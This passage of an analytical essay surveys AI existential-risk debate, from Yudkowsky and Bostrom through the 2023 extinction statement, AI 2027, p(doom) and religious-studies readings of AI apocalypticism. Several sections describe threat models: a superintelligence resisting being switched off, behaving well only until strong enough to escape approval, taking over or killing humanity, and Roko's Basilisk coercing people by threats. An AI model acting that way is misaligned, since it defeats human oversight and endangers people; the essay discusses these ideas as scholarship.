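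Two years later he no longer assumed that he would survive it. In *Singularity, Breaker of Dreams* (Yudkowsky, 1998), he was still sure that superhuman minds would be ethical, but not that their ethics would stop them from taking people apart for spare atoms. He said he was willing to accept a painful death for himself, for those he loved and for the entire human race, and asked whether it would be so horrible if humanity died "giving birth to something greater". He wrote that the odds of these outcomes could vary from 0 to 90 per cent without much affecting his dedication. The post ends with the line "I am become Singularity, Breaker of Dreams", a play on Oppenheimer's words about the atomic bomb.

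Yudkowsky later reconstructed the argument behind this attitude in *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*. If life has no meaning, all outcomes are equally good, and that possibility makes no difference to what anyone should do. People should therefore act as if life has a meaning. Since they have failed to discover it, they should build a superintelligence that can. The argument depends on the assumption, which he had not noticed, that any mind able to work out what is right will also do it.

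*Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (Yudkowsky, 2001) already treated benevolence as something that designers would have to build in. Yudkowsky's 2008 essay *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* dates his full reversal to late 2002. Until then, according to the essay, he had believed that nanotechnology might destroy humanity but that the Singularity itself could not go wrong. He then looked back at his 1997 designs, saw what they would have done if they had worked, and decided to stop until he knew how to build such a machine safely.

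The old posts confirm his early enthusiasm, but the evidence that he changed his mind suddenly is his own memory, which he warned readers not to trust. His case also shows that a high estimate of the danger does not by itself turn someone against AI. In 1998 a 90 per cent chance of disaster would hardly have put him off, and he had to stop believing that whatever a superior mind did to humanity would be right before he turned against AI.

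Yudkowsky's vocabulary also changed. On his website, he told readers to forget the word "Singularity" because it had acquired "unsavory connotations". The Singularity Institute, which he had helped to found, became the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). In *The Sheer Folly of Callow Youth*, he used "apocalypse" in its current sense, to mean a test that humanity may fail and that "does not need to be fair to you".

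### Bostrom's definition of existential risk

The philosopher Nick Bostrom included the loss of the hoped-for future in his definition of disaster. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) defines an existential risk as one whose bad outcome would "either annihilate Earth-originating intelligent life or permanently and drastically curtail its potential". It divides such disasters into four kinds, and AI could cause at least three of them.

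- **Bangs** are sudden extinctions. People ask a superintelligence to solve a mathematical problem, and it turns the whole solar system into a calculating device, killing the person who asked.
- **Crunches** leave humanity alive but unable ever to reach a "posthuman" stage, with abilities far beyond those of people today. The technology might simply prove too difficult.
- **Shrieks** lead to a posthuman world that realises only a sliver of what would have been desirable, perhaps because a superintelligence has faulty goals or because a small group controls it.
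- **Whimpers** are slow. A posthuman civilisation gradually and irrevocably loses the things that people value.

Under this definition, a world in which people lived much as they do now for ever would be an existential disaster. Someone who does not want a posthuman future has no reason to agree. Bostrom acknowledged part of this difficulty when he wrote that nobody can identify a shriek without knowing what is desirable, but he thought some cases would count as shrieks under most reasonable views.

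Bostrom also warned against judging these risks by how familiar they seem. Films show heroes fighting off robot warriors but hardly ever show humanity dying out suddenly, because that would not be entertaining. He suspected that people therefore overrate dramatic dangers and underrate dull ones.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) expanded the single paragraph on the calculating device into a detailed case. It argued that a machine could combine great intelligence with almost any goal, and that most goals would give it reasons to gather resources and avoid being switched off. A machine far ahead of its rivals might then be able to impose its goal on the world. Developers would try to give a superintelligence good aims, but Bostrom argued that they could fail, because people do not know how to specify such aims precisely and a machine might behave well only until it was strong enough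 not to need their approval. He still hoped for a blissful posthuman future. Fitch's *Letter from Utopia*, an interview about the book, took its title from an earlier essay in which Bostrom imagined a message from such a future.

### What the 2023 statement left out

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence statement signed by AI scientists and the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The signatories held that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists among them Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, winners of the Turing Award, the highest honour in computing.

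The sentence covers only part of what Bostrom had defined.

| Outcome | Existential disaster in Bostrom's sense? | Extinction? |
|---|---|---|
| An AI system kills everyone | Yes | Yes |
| AI systems keep people safe and comfortable, but people can never take back control | Yes, if this drastically limits what humanity could become | No |
| A small group uses AI to fix the world's values for ever | Yes, on the same condition | No |
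| A virus designed with AI kills half of humanity, and civilisation recovers | No | No |

The two middle cases are serious. Bostrom compared a disaster of this type to a life sentence, which leaves the prisoner alive but takes away most of what life could have been. In the press release, the organisation's director, Dan Hendrycks, listed "disempowerment" among the immediate risks of AI and mentioned the threat to human existence separately. Someone who read only these texts might not realise that a permanent loss of control could be an existential disaster even if nobody died.

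There were good reasons for the shorter wording. According to the statement's preamble, quoted in DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), people found it hard to voice concern about the most severe risks, and a succinct statement might help. Critch and Krueger (2020), in *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)*, had also focused on extinction because it was relatively concrete and most people could agree that it mattered. A signatory who disliked the idea of a posthuman future could endorse the 2023 statement but might have hesitated over Bostrom's "potential".

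People had confused existential risk with extinction before. IEET's *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk* observes that writers more often use "existential risk" to mean the end of the species, and finds a hint of that usage in Bostrom's own paper. An announcement of the statement, *Statement on AI extinction signed by AGI labs top academics*, expresses hope that it will make "AI x-risk" a more acceptable subject, as if existential risk and extinction were the same.

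Dropping "potential" also removed the last trace of the better world from the sentence, but such people still describe that world in their longer writings. Critch and Krueger begin with the hope that AI will relieve poverty and speed up medical research, and they regret that extinction would prevent humanity from ever enjoying these benefits. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a review that counts permanent disempowerment among existential risks, promises that "an extraordinary future awaits" if people can cooperate. In both works humanity has to survive to reach the better world, unlike in Moravec's book, where machines replace humanity on the way there.

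### The argument of If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the president of MIRI, published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. Their thesis, which Lawfare quotes in a critical review, is that if anyone builds a superintelligence with methods remotely like the present ones, everyone on Earth will die. Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025), in *The Problem*, an essay that Yudkowsky and Soares helped to write, present much the same case in order:

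1. Machines can become far more capable than people, because no law of physics sets a limit at the human level.
2. A superintelligence will pursue goals. Companies want systems that do so, and solving a problem over a long period is essentially the same thing.
3. Its goals will be the wrong ones. Developers do not write goals into an AI system as they would write ordinary software. In the book's phrase, such systems are "grown, not crafted".
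4. A superintelligence with the wrong goals will kill everyone, because most of the things it might want would leave no room for human life.
5. Governments can still prevent this by stopping the technology.

Wiener had worried about a machine pursuing a goal that its owner had chosen badly. The third premise is more pessimistic, since it implies that the machine may end up with a different goal even if its owner chose well.

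Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, object that a book with such a title ought to be full of evidence and is not. They also complain that no observation could prove its story wrong. MIRI's essay *The problem* offers a reply to part of this. It concedes that nobody can predict exactly what a superintelligence would do, but denies that this makes good outcomes as likely as bad ones, arguing that most possible goals would be very bad for people.

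This reply is sound, but it does not settle the third premise. The proportion of bad goals among all possible goals would matter most if training picked one at random. Developers train their systems on human writing and reward the behaviour they want, which may greatly narrow the range of likely goals or may only teach a system to appear well behaved. Evidence about how training affects goals could therefore make the book's conclusion more or less likely, even if nobody can test that conclusion in advance.

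AI Impacts' *Argument for AI x-risk from effective malign agents* calls a similar argument a quantitative question and not a purely logical one. Suppose someone gives each of the first four premises a probability of 80 per cent, assuming the earlier ones are true, and is certain that somebody will build the machine. The probability of extinction by this route is then 0.8 to the fourth power, or about 41 per cent. To reach 90 per cent, the four probabilities would have to average about 97 per cent. MIRI's research leaders put the probability of extinction at "upward of 90%" if governments do not respond aggressively in the near future, so they must be nearly certain of every step.

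People who accept the other premises disagree about the fourth. Asterisk's *More Was Possible* reports wide agreement among AI safety advocates that a superintelligence would be able and inclined to take over the world, but less agreement that it would kill everyone. A machine might keep people alive, as Butler imagined, or leave them a small share of what it controlled. That would still be an existential disaster by Bostrom's definition. Nielsen (2025), in *ASI existential risk*, thinks the focus on rogue machines is a mistake. Readers who find a machine revolt implausible may wrongly conclude that there is no danger. In his view, the basic danger is the power that superintelligence would give to whoever used it, including easier ways to make terrible weapons. Joy made much the same argument about knowledge in 2000.

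### Dates in AI 2027

Yudkowsky and Soares do not predict when anyone will build a superintelligence. In April 2025 Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and four colleagues published *AI 2027*, a scenario that tells a similar story with dates. A fictional American company uses AI to speed up its own research until, during 2027, its systems far surpass people. The scenario has two endings. In one, the company keeps racing against China, and in 2030 its AI kills almost everyone with biological weapons. In the other, the company slows down and makes its systems safe, and the world becomes rich and peaceful, though a small committee holds enormous power.

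Dates make a forecast easier to check, force the forecaster to explain what happens between one step and the next, and give readers a sense of how little time governments might have. AI 2027 is open to the objection that nobody knows enough to be so precise, and that a delay in one early step would postpone everything after it. Its writers replied that they considered 2027 the single most likely year, but thought the event about as likely to come somewhat later. A reader who knows only the title could easily mistake the year for a confident prediction.

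Checking the forecast dates would not settle whether AI will cause human extinction. AI systems could take over most AI research in 2027 without turning against people, and the danger might be the same if this happened in 2035. A forecast can also affect what it predicts. In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) compares expectations about AI to a rumour that a bank will fail, which can cause the failure by leading customers to withdraw their money. A government that believed *AI 2027* might enter the AI race sooner, or might stop it.

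### One number, two predictions

People who follow AI often sum up their fears as p(doom), their estimate of the probability that AI leads to an existential catastrophe. They frequently leave both the outcome and the period undefined. Suppose that at the end of 2026 Anna and Ben each give a p(doom) of 20 per cent. Anna means the chance that AI will kill everyone within ten years, while Ben means the chance that AI will cause people to permanently lose control of their future within a hundred years. Ben thinks extinction accounts for only a quarter of that risk, which puts his estimate of extinction at 5 per cent.

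Ben therefore puts the probability of extinction at 5 per cent over a century, while Anna puts it at 20 per cent over a decade. If we spread each risk evenly over its period, the chance of extinction each year is about 2.2 per cent for Anna and 0.05 per cent for Ben. She thinks extinction is more than forty times as likely in any given year, although they gave the same p(doom). If Carla puts the chance that AI will kill everyone this century at 5 per cent, she may agree with Ben completely, yet her p(doom) looks much lower than his.

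Estimates of the risk are hard to compare because they differ in the outcomes, causes and conditions they cover, and some give no period. Joy quoted the philosopher John Leslie's figure of at least 30 per cent for human extinction, and Kurzweil's belief that humanity had "a better than even chance of making it through". He gave no period for either, and pointed out that they ignored many horrible outcomes short of extinction. Bostrom wrote in 2002 that it would be misguided to put the probability of an existential disaster below 25 per cent, but he was counting every cause, including nuclear war and nanotechnology. MIRI's figure of more than 90 per cent depends on governments failing to act. Someone who accepted 90 per cent on that condition, but thought there was an even chance that governments would act and succeed, would put the overall risk at 45 per cent.

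### Catastrophe without a day of disaster

Jedlička examines two accounts from 2025 of a catastrophe that nobody could date, even in hindsight. The philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh distinguishes a "decisive" disaster, in which AI suddenly overwhelms humanity, from an "accumulative" one, in which smaller harms build up. Her example combines manipulation, threats to digital and biological security, mass surveillance, loss of trust, economic disruption and violations of rights. None of these would end civilisation alone, but each weakens society's ability to cope with the others, until society collapses under a shock it could once have absorbed.

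Jan Kulveit and colleagues describe a version that does not require a collapse, which they call "gradual disempowerment". In it, AI systems replace workers and then managers, so the economy no longer depends on people. They also produce more and more of the culture people consume. Governments come to rely on AI for administration and need citizens less. Institutions slowly stop serving human interests, and the process becomes practically impossible to reverse. The AI systems need not rebel or deceive anyone, because people hand over each task for sensible reasons.

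The idea of a slow loss of control is older than these papers. In 2000, Joy took seriously the passage about drifting into dependence, and Bostrom's "whimpers" were gradual and irrevocable. But such a loss is hard to express in the language of the 2023 statement, because people might still be alive at the end of it and there might never be a moment to raise the alarm.

Jedlička mainly objects that people in these scenarios hardly fight back. He points out that the feedback in both accounts only makes things worse, whereas in history people have organised against technologies, governments have changed course and conflicts have broken out. He expects serious social conflict over AI, perhaps before the most advanced systems exist. A defender of gradual disempowerment could answer that opposition has usually succeeded because the people opposing were needed. Workers could strike because employers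 had nobody to replace them, and rulers made concessions to people whose taxes and military service they relied on. If AI removes that dependence, protest may continue but achieve less. Much therefore depends on whether people object early enough for withdrawing their labour to do some damage.

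## Studies by scholars of religion: comparison and fieldwork

Since 2006 the scholar of religion Robert Geraci has compared ancient Jewish and Christian apocalypses with the forecasts of Moravec and Kurzweil, in which people copy their minds into machines and escape death. He calls the movement behind these forecasts "Apocalyptic AI". Two later scholars, Beth Singler and Syed Mustafa Ali, start from his comparison. Singler observed people discussing the future of AI, and Ali thinks Geraci overlooked race.

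### Geraci's four points

In *Apocalyptic AI*, Geraci (2008) identified three features of early Jewish and Christian apocalypticism that recur in popular books on robotics: alienation from the present world, longing for a heavenly new one, and the transformation of humans so they can live there. In *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism*, Geraci and Robinson (2019) added a fourth feature, a universe divided into two opposed parts, and listed it first. The AI passages in the table below are among those Geraci cites in *The Popular Appeal of Apocalyptic AI* (2010). Most of the ancient passages appear in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity. Then came new religious movement*, an extract from one of his later books.

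| Feature | Religious text | AI text |
|---|---|---|
| A divided world | 1 Enoch and Revelation set good against evil and heaven against earth | Moravec and Kurzweil set mind against body and machine against biology |
| Alienation | 1 Enoch: "We hoped to be the head and have become the tail" | Moravec, *Mind Children*: the loss of knowledge is "the worst aspect of personal death" |
| A new world | Revelation 21: a new heaven and a new earth | Moravec, *Robot*: machines spread through space and leave "a subtler world" of thought |
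| Transformed people | 1 Corinthians 15: flesh and blood cannot inherit the kingdom of God, so believers will change | Moravec and Kurzweil: people upload their minds, and computers simulate the dead |

The last three rows match closely, and Geraci finds other similarities. In Revelation, Christ reigns for a thousand years before God replaces the old world. Moravec likewise expects a comfortable age on earth, supported by robots, before machines replace biological life. Ancient believers thought that God had fixed the course of events in advance, while Moravec and Kurzweil think evolution and the growth of computing power make the future they predict inevitable.

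The two groups of writers are less alike in how they divide the world. The ancient texts divide it morally, and evil powers are winning. Moravec and Kurzweil describe no evil powers, and the problems they want to escape are slow learning, forgetting and death. Geraci himself points out that most apocalyptic believers objected to the bodies of sinful humanity, not to bodies in general. Paul expected a better body, whereas Kurzweil wrote that in a virtual environment "a virtual body will do just fine".

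Geraci's list also omits judgement. In the classical apocalypse God punishes the wicked and vindicates the faithful, but in Moravec's forecast nobody's fate depends on how they behaved. A scholar who began with the ancient plot instead of the books on robotics would probably have included judgement, and the forecast would have looked less like an apocalypse.

### Inherited or only similar

Geraci makes a causal claim as well as a comparison. In his 2010 article, he calls the belief in uploading "the result of pervasive Judaeo-Christian apocalyptic beliefs". Ben Jones would ask for an explicit mention of apocalyptic ideas, and there is little evidence of one. Kurzweil has called his work a "spiritual quest" and written of the need for a new religion, but neither remark refers to an apocalypse. Nearly all the writers Geraci studied reject the God of the Bible, and Moravec's acknowledged sources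 include science fiction.

Japan provides better evidence that religion affects how people imagine robots, because it has different religious traditions and people there apparently imagine robots differently. In Shinto, an indigenous Japanese tradition, manufactured objects can have spiritual power, as rocks and trees can. Shinto priests performed rituals when some factories introduced robots, and the roboticist Masahiro Mori wrote that robots have the potential for buddhahood. These traditions gave robots a place in the existing world and did not require people to escape from the body.

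Geraci (2024), in *Religion among Robots*, is more cautious about Japan and credits much of its enthusiasm for robots to policymakers, scientists and industry. The article also discusses a theory by the sociologists Rodney Stark and William Bainbridge that people invented gods because they wanted immortality and no human being could supply it. People who stop believing in gods might then look to engineers for immortality. Geraci says nobody can prove this theory, but if it is right, Moravec's forecast could resemble Paul's because both men had to face death, even if Moravec took nothing from Paul.

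### People who expect only extinction

Geraci's main texts, two books by Moravec and two by Kurzweil, are hopeful, and he describes apocalyptic believers as "fundamentally optimistic". He says Hollywood films about the end of the world are properly called "eschatological", meaning concerned with last things, because no new world follows in them.

The same must be true of a forecast that AI will simply kill everyone. For example, the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares includes no complaint against the body, no better world after the catastrophe and no transformed people to live in it. It does include an approaching end of the world, but that is not one of Geraci's four points.

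Thelot's *The AI Apocalypse* (2026) fits the fearful forecasts into a religious plot by joining them to the hopeful ones. In the combined story, AI promises to free people from their flawed bodies, people lose their jobs, a superintelligence threatens everyone, a researcher intervenes like a saviour, and an age of abundance follows. The opening promise comes from optimists such as Kurzweil and the threat from their critics, so few people believe the whole story. Thelot writes that in both the Christian and the AI narratives the cataclysm is "not only inevitable but necessary" for paradise. That could describe the views of some hopeful forecasters, but people who warn of extinction want to prevent the cataclysm, and extinction would leave nobody to enjoy a paradise.

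### Singler's conference and forum

Fieldwork can show how people talk about these ideas among themselves, which books cannot. The anthropologist Singler observed one group as an example of "existential hope" and another as an example of "existential despair". She presented the results at a 2018 conference in Bedford, England.

The hopeful group met for a two-day transhumanist conference at an old British university. Transhumanists want to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing and death. A philosophical society founded by undergraduates organised the conference, and about 60 people attended, most of them young white men. Singler joined a discussion group for newcomers. One speaker, whom she calls E, argued that there was a strong ethical duty to eliminate unpleasant experiences in all sentient beings, perhaps by altering people to be happier from birth. People then raised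 *Brave New World*, Aldous Huxley's novel about a society that uses a drug to keep its lower classes content. E replied that Huxley's society was stagnant, whereas happier people would be more active and want to explore. The discussion then turned to descendants who might live among the stars and no longer be recognisably human.

The society was looking for a single rule to guide all ethical decisions. When Singler suggested to the newcomers' group that this sounded like religious talk about God, they strongly denied it. She still concludes that transhumanists draw on religious language, "perhaps unconsciously". This claim is hard to test because their denials cannot count against it. Her finding that anxiety lay beneath the hope is better supported, since E spoke openly of an urgent need to end suffering.

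Singler's example of despair is LessWrong, a web forum that Yudkowsky founded for people who want to reason better. In a 2016 survey, 84 per cent of the members who answered a question about religion said they held no religious views. Singler concentrates on Roko's Basilisk, a thought experiment that a member called Roko posted in 2010. It runs roughly as follows.

1. A future superintelligence could end suffering and let humanity flourish.
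2. If it cared only about the greatest total good, it would want people in the past to have worked to create it.
3. It would therefore punish those who had known it was possible and had not helped. Fear of this punishment could influence people before the machine existed.
4. Death would be no escape, because the machine could simulate the dead and torment the copies for ever.
5. Anyone who has read this argument knows that the machine is possible, so reading it puts a person at risk.

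The name comes from the last step, since a basilisk is a mythical creature that turns anyone who sees it to stone. Yudkowsky banned the subject and wrote that the post had caused "actual psychological damage" to at least some readers. The ban probably helped make the story famous. Some members recognised a version of Pascal's wager, the argument that it is prudent to believe in God because the possible loss from not believing is infinite, and others said they had heard the same thing at Sunday school.

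Roko's story includes a judgement, which is missing from Geraci's four points, and a hell. That makes it much more like Christian teaching than an ordinary forecast of extinction is. But it is a poor guide to what most people on the forum feared, because the machine in the story benefits humanity and the species survives. The third step of the argument also has a gap. Once the machine exists, punishing people cannot make them build it any sooner, so the machine would need some further reason to carry out the threat.

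Singler adapts an idea from the anthropologist Mary Douglas, who connected taboos with "matter out of place". Singler suggests that AI frightens people because it is "mind out of place", an apparent mind where they do not expect one. This might explain unease about a robot that moves like a person. It explains the fear of Roko's readers less well, because they were afraid of what a machine might do to them.

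On LessWrong, Singler mostly read what members wrote without taking part, and she reports no interviews with them. This kept her from influencing the discussion, but it also meant she could not ask who had been frightened, or how badly. The main evidence of harm is Yudkowsky's statement about other people. Readers who were not troubled by the post had little reason to say so, and some of the most upset may also have kept quiet. It is also hard to tell from tweets how frightened people were. When a video of a leaping robot came out in 2018, people wrote things like "Kill it now", but Singler notes that some of the reactions were jokes. Because she chose one group to illustrate hope and the other to illustrate despair, her study cannot show how common either feeling is.

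### Ali on race and empire

Ali, who works in computing at the Open University in Britain, objects that Geraci's account leaves out race and colonial history. Geraci wrote that Apocalyptic AI reflects "our traditionally religious concerns", and Ali asks whom "our" includes. In his view, Geraci presents a European tradition as if it belonged to everyone.

Ali points out that Geraci discusses the wish for a purified body without considering skin, although Europeans used skin colour to decide who counted as fully human. He also thinks Geraci says too little about Islam, which Christian Europe treated as its great enemy. The twelfth-century monk Joachim of Fiore, whose theory of three ages of history influenced later Western ideas of progress, identified the Muslim ruler Saladin as a figure of the Antichrist. Christopher Columbus held similar beliefs and wanted to liberate Jerusalem. If Ali is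 right about this ancestry, the tradition Geraci traces in AI forecasts was connected with crusade and conquest centuries ago.

Ali then goes much further, suggesting that talk of existential risk from AI may be a strategy, possibly only a rhetorical one, for preserving white dominance. He connects it with "White Crisis", his term for the anxiety among white people when others challenge that dominance. His evidence is that the people involved are overwhelmingly white, male and Western, and that their ideas have European roots. This is a good reason to ask whose future they have in mind, but it does not show why they are worried, since a mostly white group could fear AI for reasons unrelated to race. Ali also connects the urgency of transhumanism with a recent resurgence of white anxiety, citing Brexit and Donald Trump's first election. But AI was improving quickly in the same years, which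 explains the urgency more simply. He says White Crisis contributes to these ideas but is not their only cause, which makes his claim more cautious but also harder to check.

Ali (2024), in *AI and/as Racialised Political Theology*, proposes thinking of AI as white supremacy itself and as something that is coming to occupy the position of a god. Other critics had called AI a tool of white supremacy.

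Geraci welcomed the original criticism, which he and Robinson called a "powerful remonstrance" that showed the importance of critical race theory to their field. They accepted that Geraci had left something out but did not say whether Ali was right about existential risk. Geraci's 2024 article discusses colonialism but does not cite Ali. Drawing on the historian David Chidester, Geraci describes how Europeans in southern Africa recognised that the Khoikhoi had a religion when relations were peaceful, and denied it when they wanted land. He worries that people could one day treat intelligent robots in the same way. Ali, by contrast, wrote about the racial history behind the forecasts.

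### From resemblance to falsehood

In the same article, Geraci says he only wants to describe the new promises of immortality, without supporting or rejecting them. He had been less neutral a few years earlier in his 2018 essay *Engineering Prophecies*, where he argued that the resemblance to religious prophecy makes immortal robot bodies less likely, because no apocalyptic vision has yet come true. Thelot applies the same reasoning to warnings and concludes that they matter less for policy than as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties".

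This does not prove that the warnings are false. A man may fear floods because he grew up with the story of Noah, and still live below a cracked dam. Someone has to inspect the dam to find out whether he is in danger.

The argument is much better as a claim about probability. Thelot cites a Wikipedia list of more than 200 predictions of the end of the world, and the world has survived every predicted date so far. If the prediction about AI is just another entry on that list, it deserves little weight. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard way to estimate such a probability, divides the number of past successes plus one by the number of past trials plus two. After 200 failed predictions, it gives the next one a 1 in 202 chance of coming true, or about 0.5 per cent.

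But evidence about AI can raise that figure. Suppose someone starts at 0.5 per cent and then finds evidence that is 20 times as likely to appear if AI will cause a catastrophe as if it will not. The odds rise from 1:201 to 20:201, a probability of about 9 per cent. These numbers are only illustrative, but strong evidence about AI could outweigh a long record of failed prophecies in the same way.

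AI's place on the list is also doubtful. Most of the entries come from Judaism, Christianity or Islam, and forecasts based on visions or scripture are a poor guide to forecasts based on engineering. Geraci concedes that technical progress is measurable, which makes it more promising evidence than a vision, though he doubts that exponential growth can last. He also wrote in 2018 that Moravec's future seemed little closer than it had in the 1980s. That judgement is now badly out of date for machine intelligence, although nobody has uploaded a mind.

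A fairer comparison might be with earlier predictions about AI, many of which were also wrong. *The Credibility of Apocalyptic Claims* attributes their failure to the religious context in which people make them. It compares the philosopher Toby Ord's warnings about AI with those of some evangelicals rather than those of climate scientists, yet still concludes that AI poses "a very real risk to humanity". Some of the predictions were wrong only about timing, such as Good's guess that machines would transform science in 1978. Someone who gets the date wrong may still be right that a machine is coming, and the error is weak evidence of what the machine would do.

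Nobody would survive to record a correct forecast of extinction, so any record that people can read will contain only failed ones, whether extinction was always very unlikely or humanity has been lucky. But many religious prophecies foretold a judgement or the return of a saviour, which people would have noticed, so their failure still counts as evidence. A very dangerous world would probably also have produced more disasters that killed much of humanity but left survivors to describe them. At most, the argument removes a reason to doubt extinction forecasts, and it gives no reason to believe them.

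Resemblance to religion is more useful for judging people's confidence than for judging their arguments. If a forecaster would predict the end whatever the evidence, we learn nothing about AI from their p(doom). But we can still examine the argument that developers do not know how to give a system the goals they intend, regardless of why someone makes it. Anyone who discounts warnings for sounding religious should discount promises of immortality and abundance at least as heavily, because Geraci's four points fit those promises much better.

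### Thiel's Antichrist

Some participants in the debate use religious language deliberately. In September 2025, Peter Thiel, an investor who co-founded the data-analysis company Palantir, began a series of four private lectures in San Francisco about the Antichrist, the deceiver whom Christian tradition expects to appear before Christ returns. AFP's *Tech billionaire Thiel says Greta Thunberg servant of 'Antichrist'* (2025), which relays the *Washington Post*'s account of the recordings, quotes Thiel as saying that the modern Antichrist is "a Luddite who wants to stop all science" and "someone like Greta or Eliezer", meaning the climate activist Greta Thunberg and Yudkowsky. Gizmodo's *Peter Thiel Thinks the Antichrist Is ‘Someone Like’ This AI Doomer* notes that Thiel had previously funded Yudkowsky.

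Thiel argues that fear of catastrophe makes people accept worldwide regulation in exchange for safety, and that this creates the machinery of a world government that an Antichrist could take over. In a passage that the magazine Arc quotes, he says the Antichrist "talks about Armageddon nonstop" and uses the slogan "peace and safety", which people say just before sudden destruction in Paul's first letter to the Thessalonians. Arc notes that Thiel's Antichrist gains power by warning of Armageddon, whereas the traditional Antichrist takes part in it. In Thiel's account, people who campaign for a halt to AI serve the Antichrist without knowing it, so they need not be wicked.

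Theology aside, Thiel warns that emergency powers could become permanent. Bostrom's definition of existential risk can also include a permanent world tyranny. Thiel and the people he attacks therefore both fear an irreversible loss, but he expects it to come from regulation and they expect it from AI.

Lichtenberg (2026), in *Peter Thiel just gave the public its closest look yet*, objects that this Antichrist looks exactly like the people who want to regulate Thiel. Lichtenberg adds that Thiel's theory prevents debate, because nobody can discuss a regulation in good faith with someone who thinks it serves the Antichrist. Thiel's financial interest is a reason for suspicion, but it doesn't refute his argument, just as a religious origin wouldn't refute Yudkowsky's. Lonsdale, a friend of Thiel's, makes the opposite mistake in *Taking Thiel Seriously on the Antichrist* by asking readers to "consider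 the source" and citing Thiel's early support for Facebook and Trump. Neither success shows that regulating AI would lead to tyranny.

### Responses from Christians and churches

Thiel repeated the lectures near the Vatican in March 2026. He knows the Bible well, but Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel in Rome* complained that he turns apocalypse into politics by using it to interpret current events, rather than treating it in the older sense of the word, as an unveiling of God. A theologian writing for USC Dornsife focused on a passage in which Paul mentions a force that restrains the Antichrist. Paul never explains this force, so in the theologian's view Thiel's reading reveals more about Silicon Valley than about Paul.

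In Catholic Outlook's *Peter Thiel’s antichrists, Pope Leo, and the new arms race*, Lichtenberg describes "The Pope and the Antichrist", an article that Thiel and Sam Wolfe published in the religious magazine *First Things* on 15 July 2026. Lichtenberg says they draw on a 1900 story by the Russian philosopher Vladimir Solovyov, in which the Antichrist is a gifted humanitarian who wins over most Christians by offering each church what it has always wanted. Thiel and Wolfe see the same ambition in the Catholic theologian Hans Küng, who hoped that dialogue between religions would bring peace. Lichtenberg also cites reports that Thiel has extended the argument to Pope Leo XIV, because Leo is open to regulating AI.

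The Vatican had already addressed the danger in much plainer language in *Antiqua et Nova*, a doctrinal note issued in January 2025 under Leo's predecessor, Francis. In a passage on weapons, the note mentions that some AI researchers fear an "existential risk" to humanity, and says this demands serious attention. It also warns people not to put AI in the place of God. Like the secular warnings, the note treats extinction as a danger people should prevent, without presenting AI as a sign that the last days have begun.

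## Counts of how the press has written about AI and the end of the world

Researchers use content analysis, the systematic counting or coding of material in texts, to find out how often newspapers print alarming articles about AI. In one of the broadest counts, which covered English-language news from 27 countries, about 7 per cent of the articles that reported some harm from AI mentioned an existential risk. Other researchers arrived at very different figures, mostly because they counted different things.

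### The thinking machine in two science magazines

Historians disagree about who gave the public an exaggerated idea of early computers. In 1993, C. Dianne Martin used opinion polls and newspaper articles to argue that much of the public in the 1950s and early 1960s saw computers as mysterious, frightening brains that were smarter than people. Martin argued that journalists created this impression with misleading metaphors and that computer scientists tried to correct it.

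In *Imagining the thinking machine*, Natale and Ballatore examined what scientists had been telling the public about AI. They gathered about 1,240 articles from *Scientific American* and about 600 from *New Scientist*, published between 1950 and 1975, and read some 100 from each magazine closely. They chose these magazines partly because leading AI researchers wrote for them. They found that the idea of a thinking machine was as well established in the magazines as in newspapers, and that researchers had helped to establish it there.

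The articles borrowed words from biology and psychology, often misleadingly. In 1971 *New Scientist* titled a report about a robot with a sense of touch "Japanese Robot Has Real Feeling". The articles also countered present failures with predictions of future progress. In 1964 one writer was sure that within twenty years a single computer would control traffic in the busier parts of cities, and a 1960 article suggested that AI might help cure cancer. Writers argued constantly about whether any of this was possible. The physicist Louis Ridenour calculated in 1951 that a vacuum-tube machine as complex as the brain would need a skyscraper to house it and the power of Niagara to run it. Natale and Ballatore think such criticism helped the idea survive by keeping it in print, much as sceptics have done for parapsychology.

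Natale and Ballatore's evidence undermines Martin's picture of scientists as the people who corrected the press. It does not show that the journalists were blameless, because Natale and Ballatore did not re-examine Martin's newspapers. They also chose the most relevant articles to read, so they cannot say how common the exaggerations were. The scientists mainly exaggerated how clever the machines would soon be. The social worry reported from these articles is about jobs, and the end of the world is not among the themes Natale and Ballatore found.

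### Loss of control and "apocalypse" in American newspapers

Fast and Horvitz (2016), in *Long-Term Trends in the Public Perception of Artificial Intelligence*, searched more than 3 million *New York Times* articles from January 1986 to mid-2016 and found more than 8,000 paragraphs containing "artificial intelligence", "AI" or "robot". Three paid online workers read each paragraph, rated how optimistic it was, and marked any listed hopes and concerns it contained. One of the concerns was loss of control, for which the researchers gave Skynet as an example.

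The workers found only 231 mentions of losing control of AI in thirty years. If each mention was one paragraph, that is under 3 per cent of the paragraphs studied. But the proportion of AI articles that raised this fear more than tripled between the 1980s and the last years of the study. Optimistic articles outnumbered pessimistic ones by two or three to one over the whole period, and both kinds multiplied after 2009. Fast and Horvitz also trained a program on the workers' answers and ran it on Reddit comments about AI from 2010 to 2015, where the fear of losing control grew in a similar way.

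The trend in fears of losing control of AI is based on an average of about eight mentions a year, and some of those are probably mistakes. Because such fears were rare, Fast and Horvitz accepted a label if at least one of the three workers had chosen it. When they checked this rule on a different concern, military uses of AI, about one label in five was wrong. Requiring two votes would have removed the errors but missed about 40 per cent of the real cases. Loss of control is also a broader category than extinction. One of their examples, from 2009, is about scientists who discussed limits on research into systems that do society's work, "from waging war to chatting with customers on the phone".

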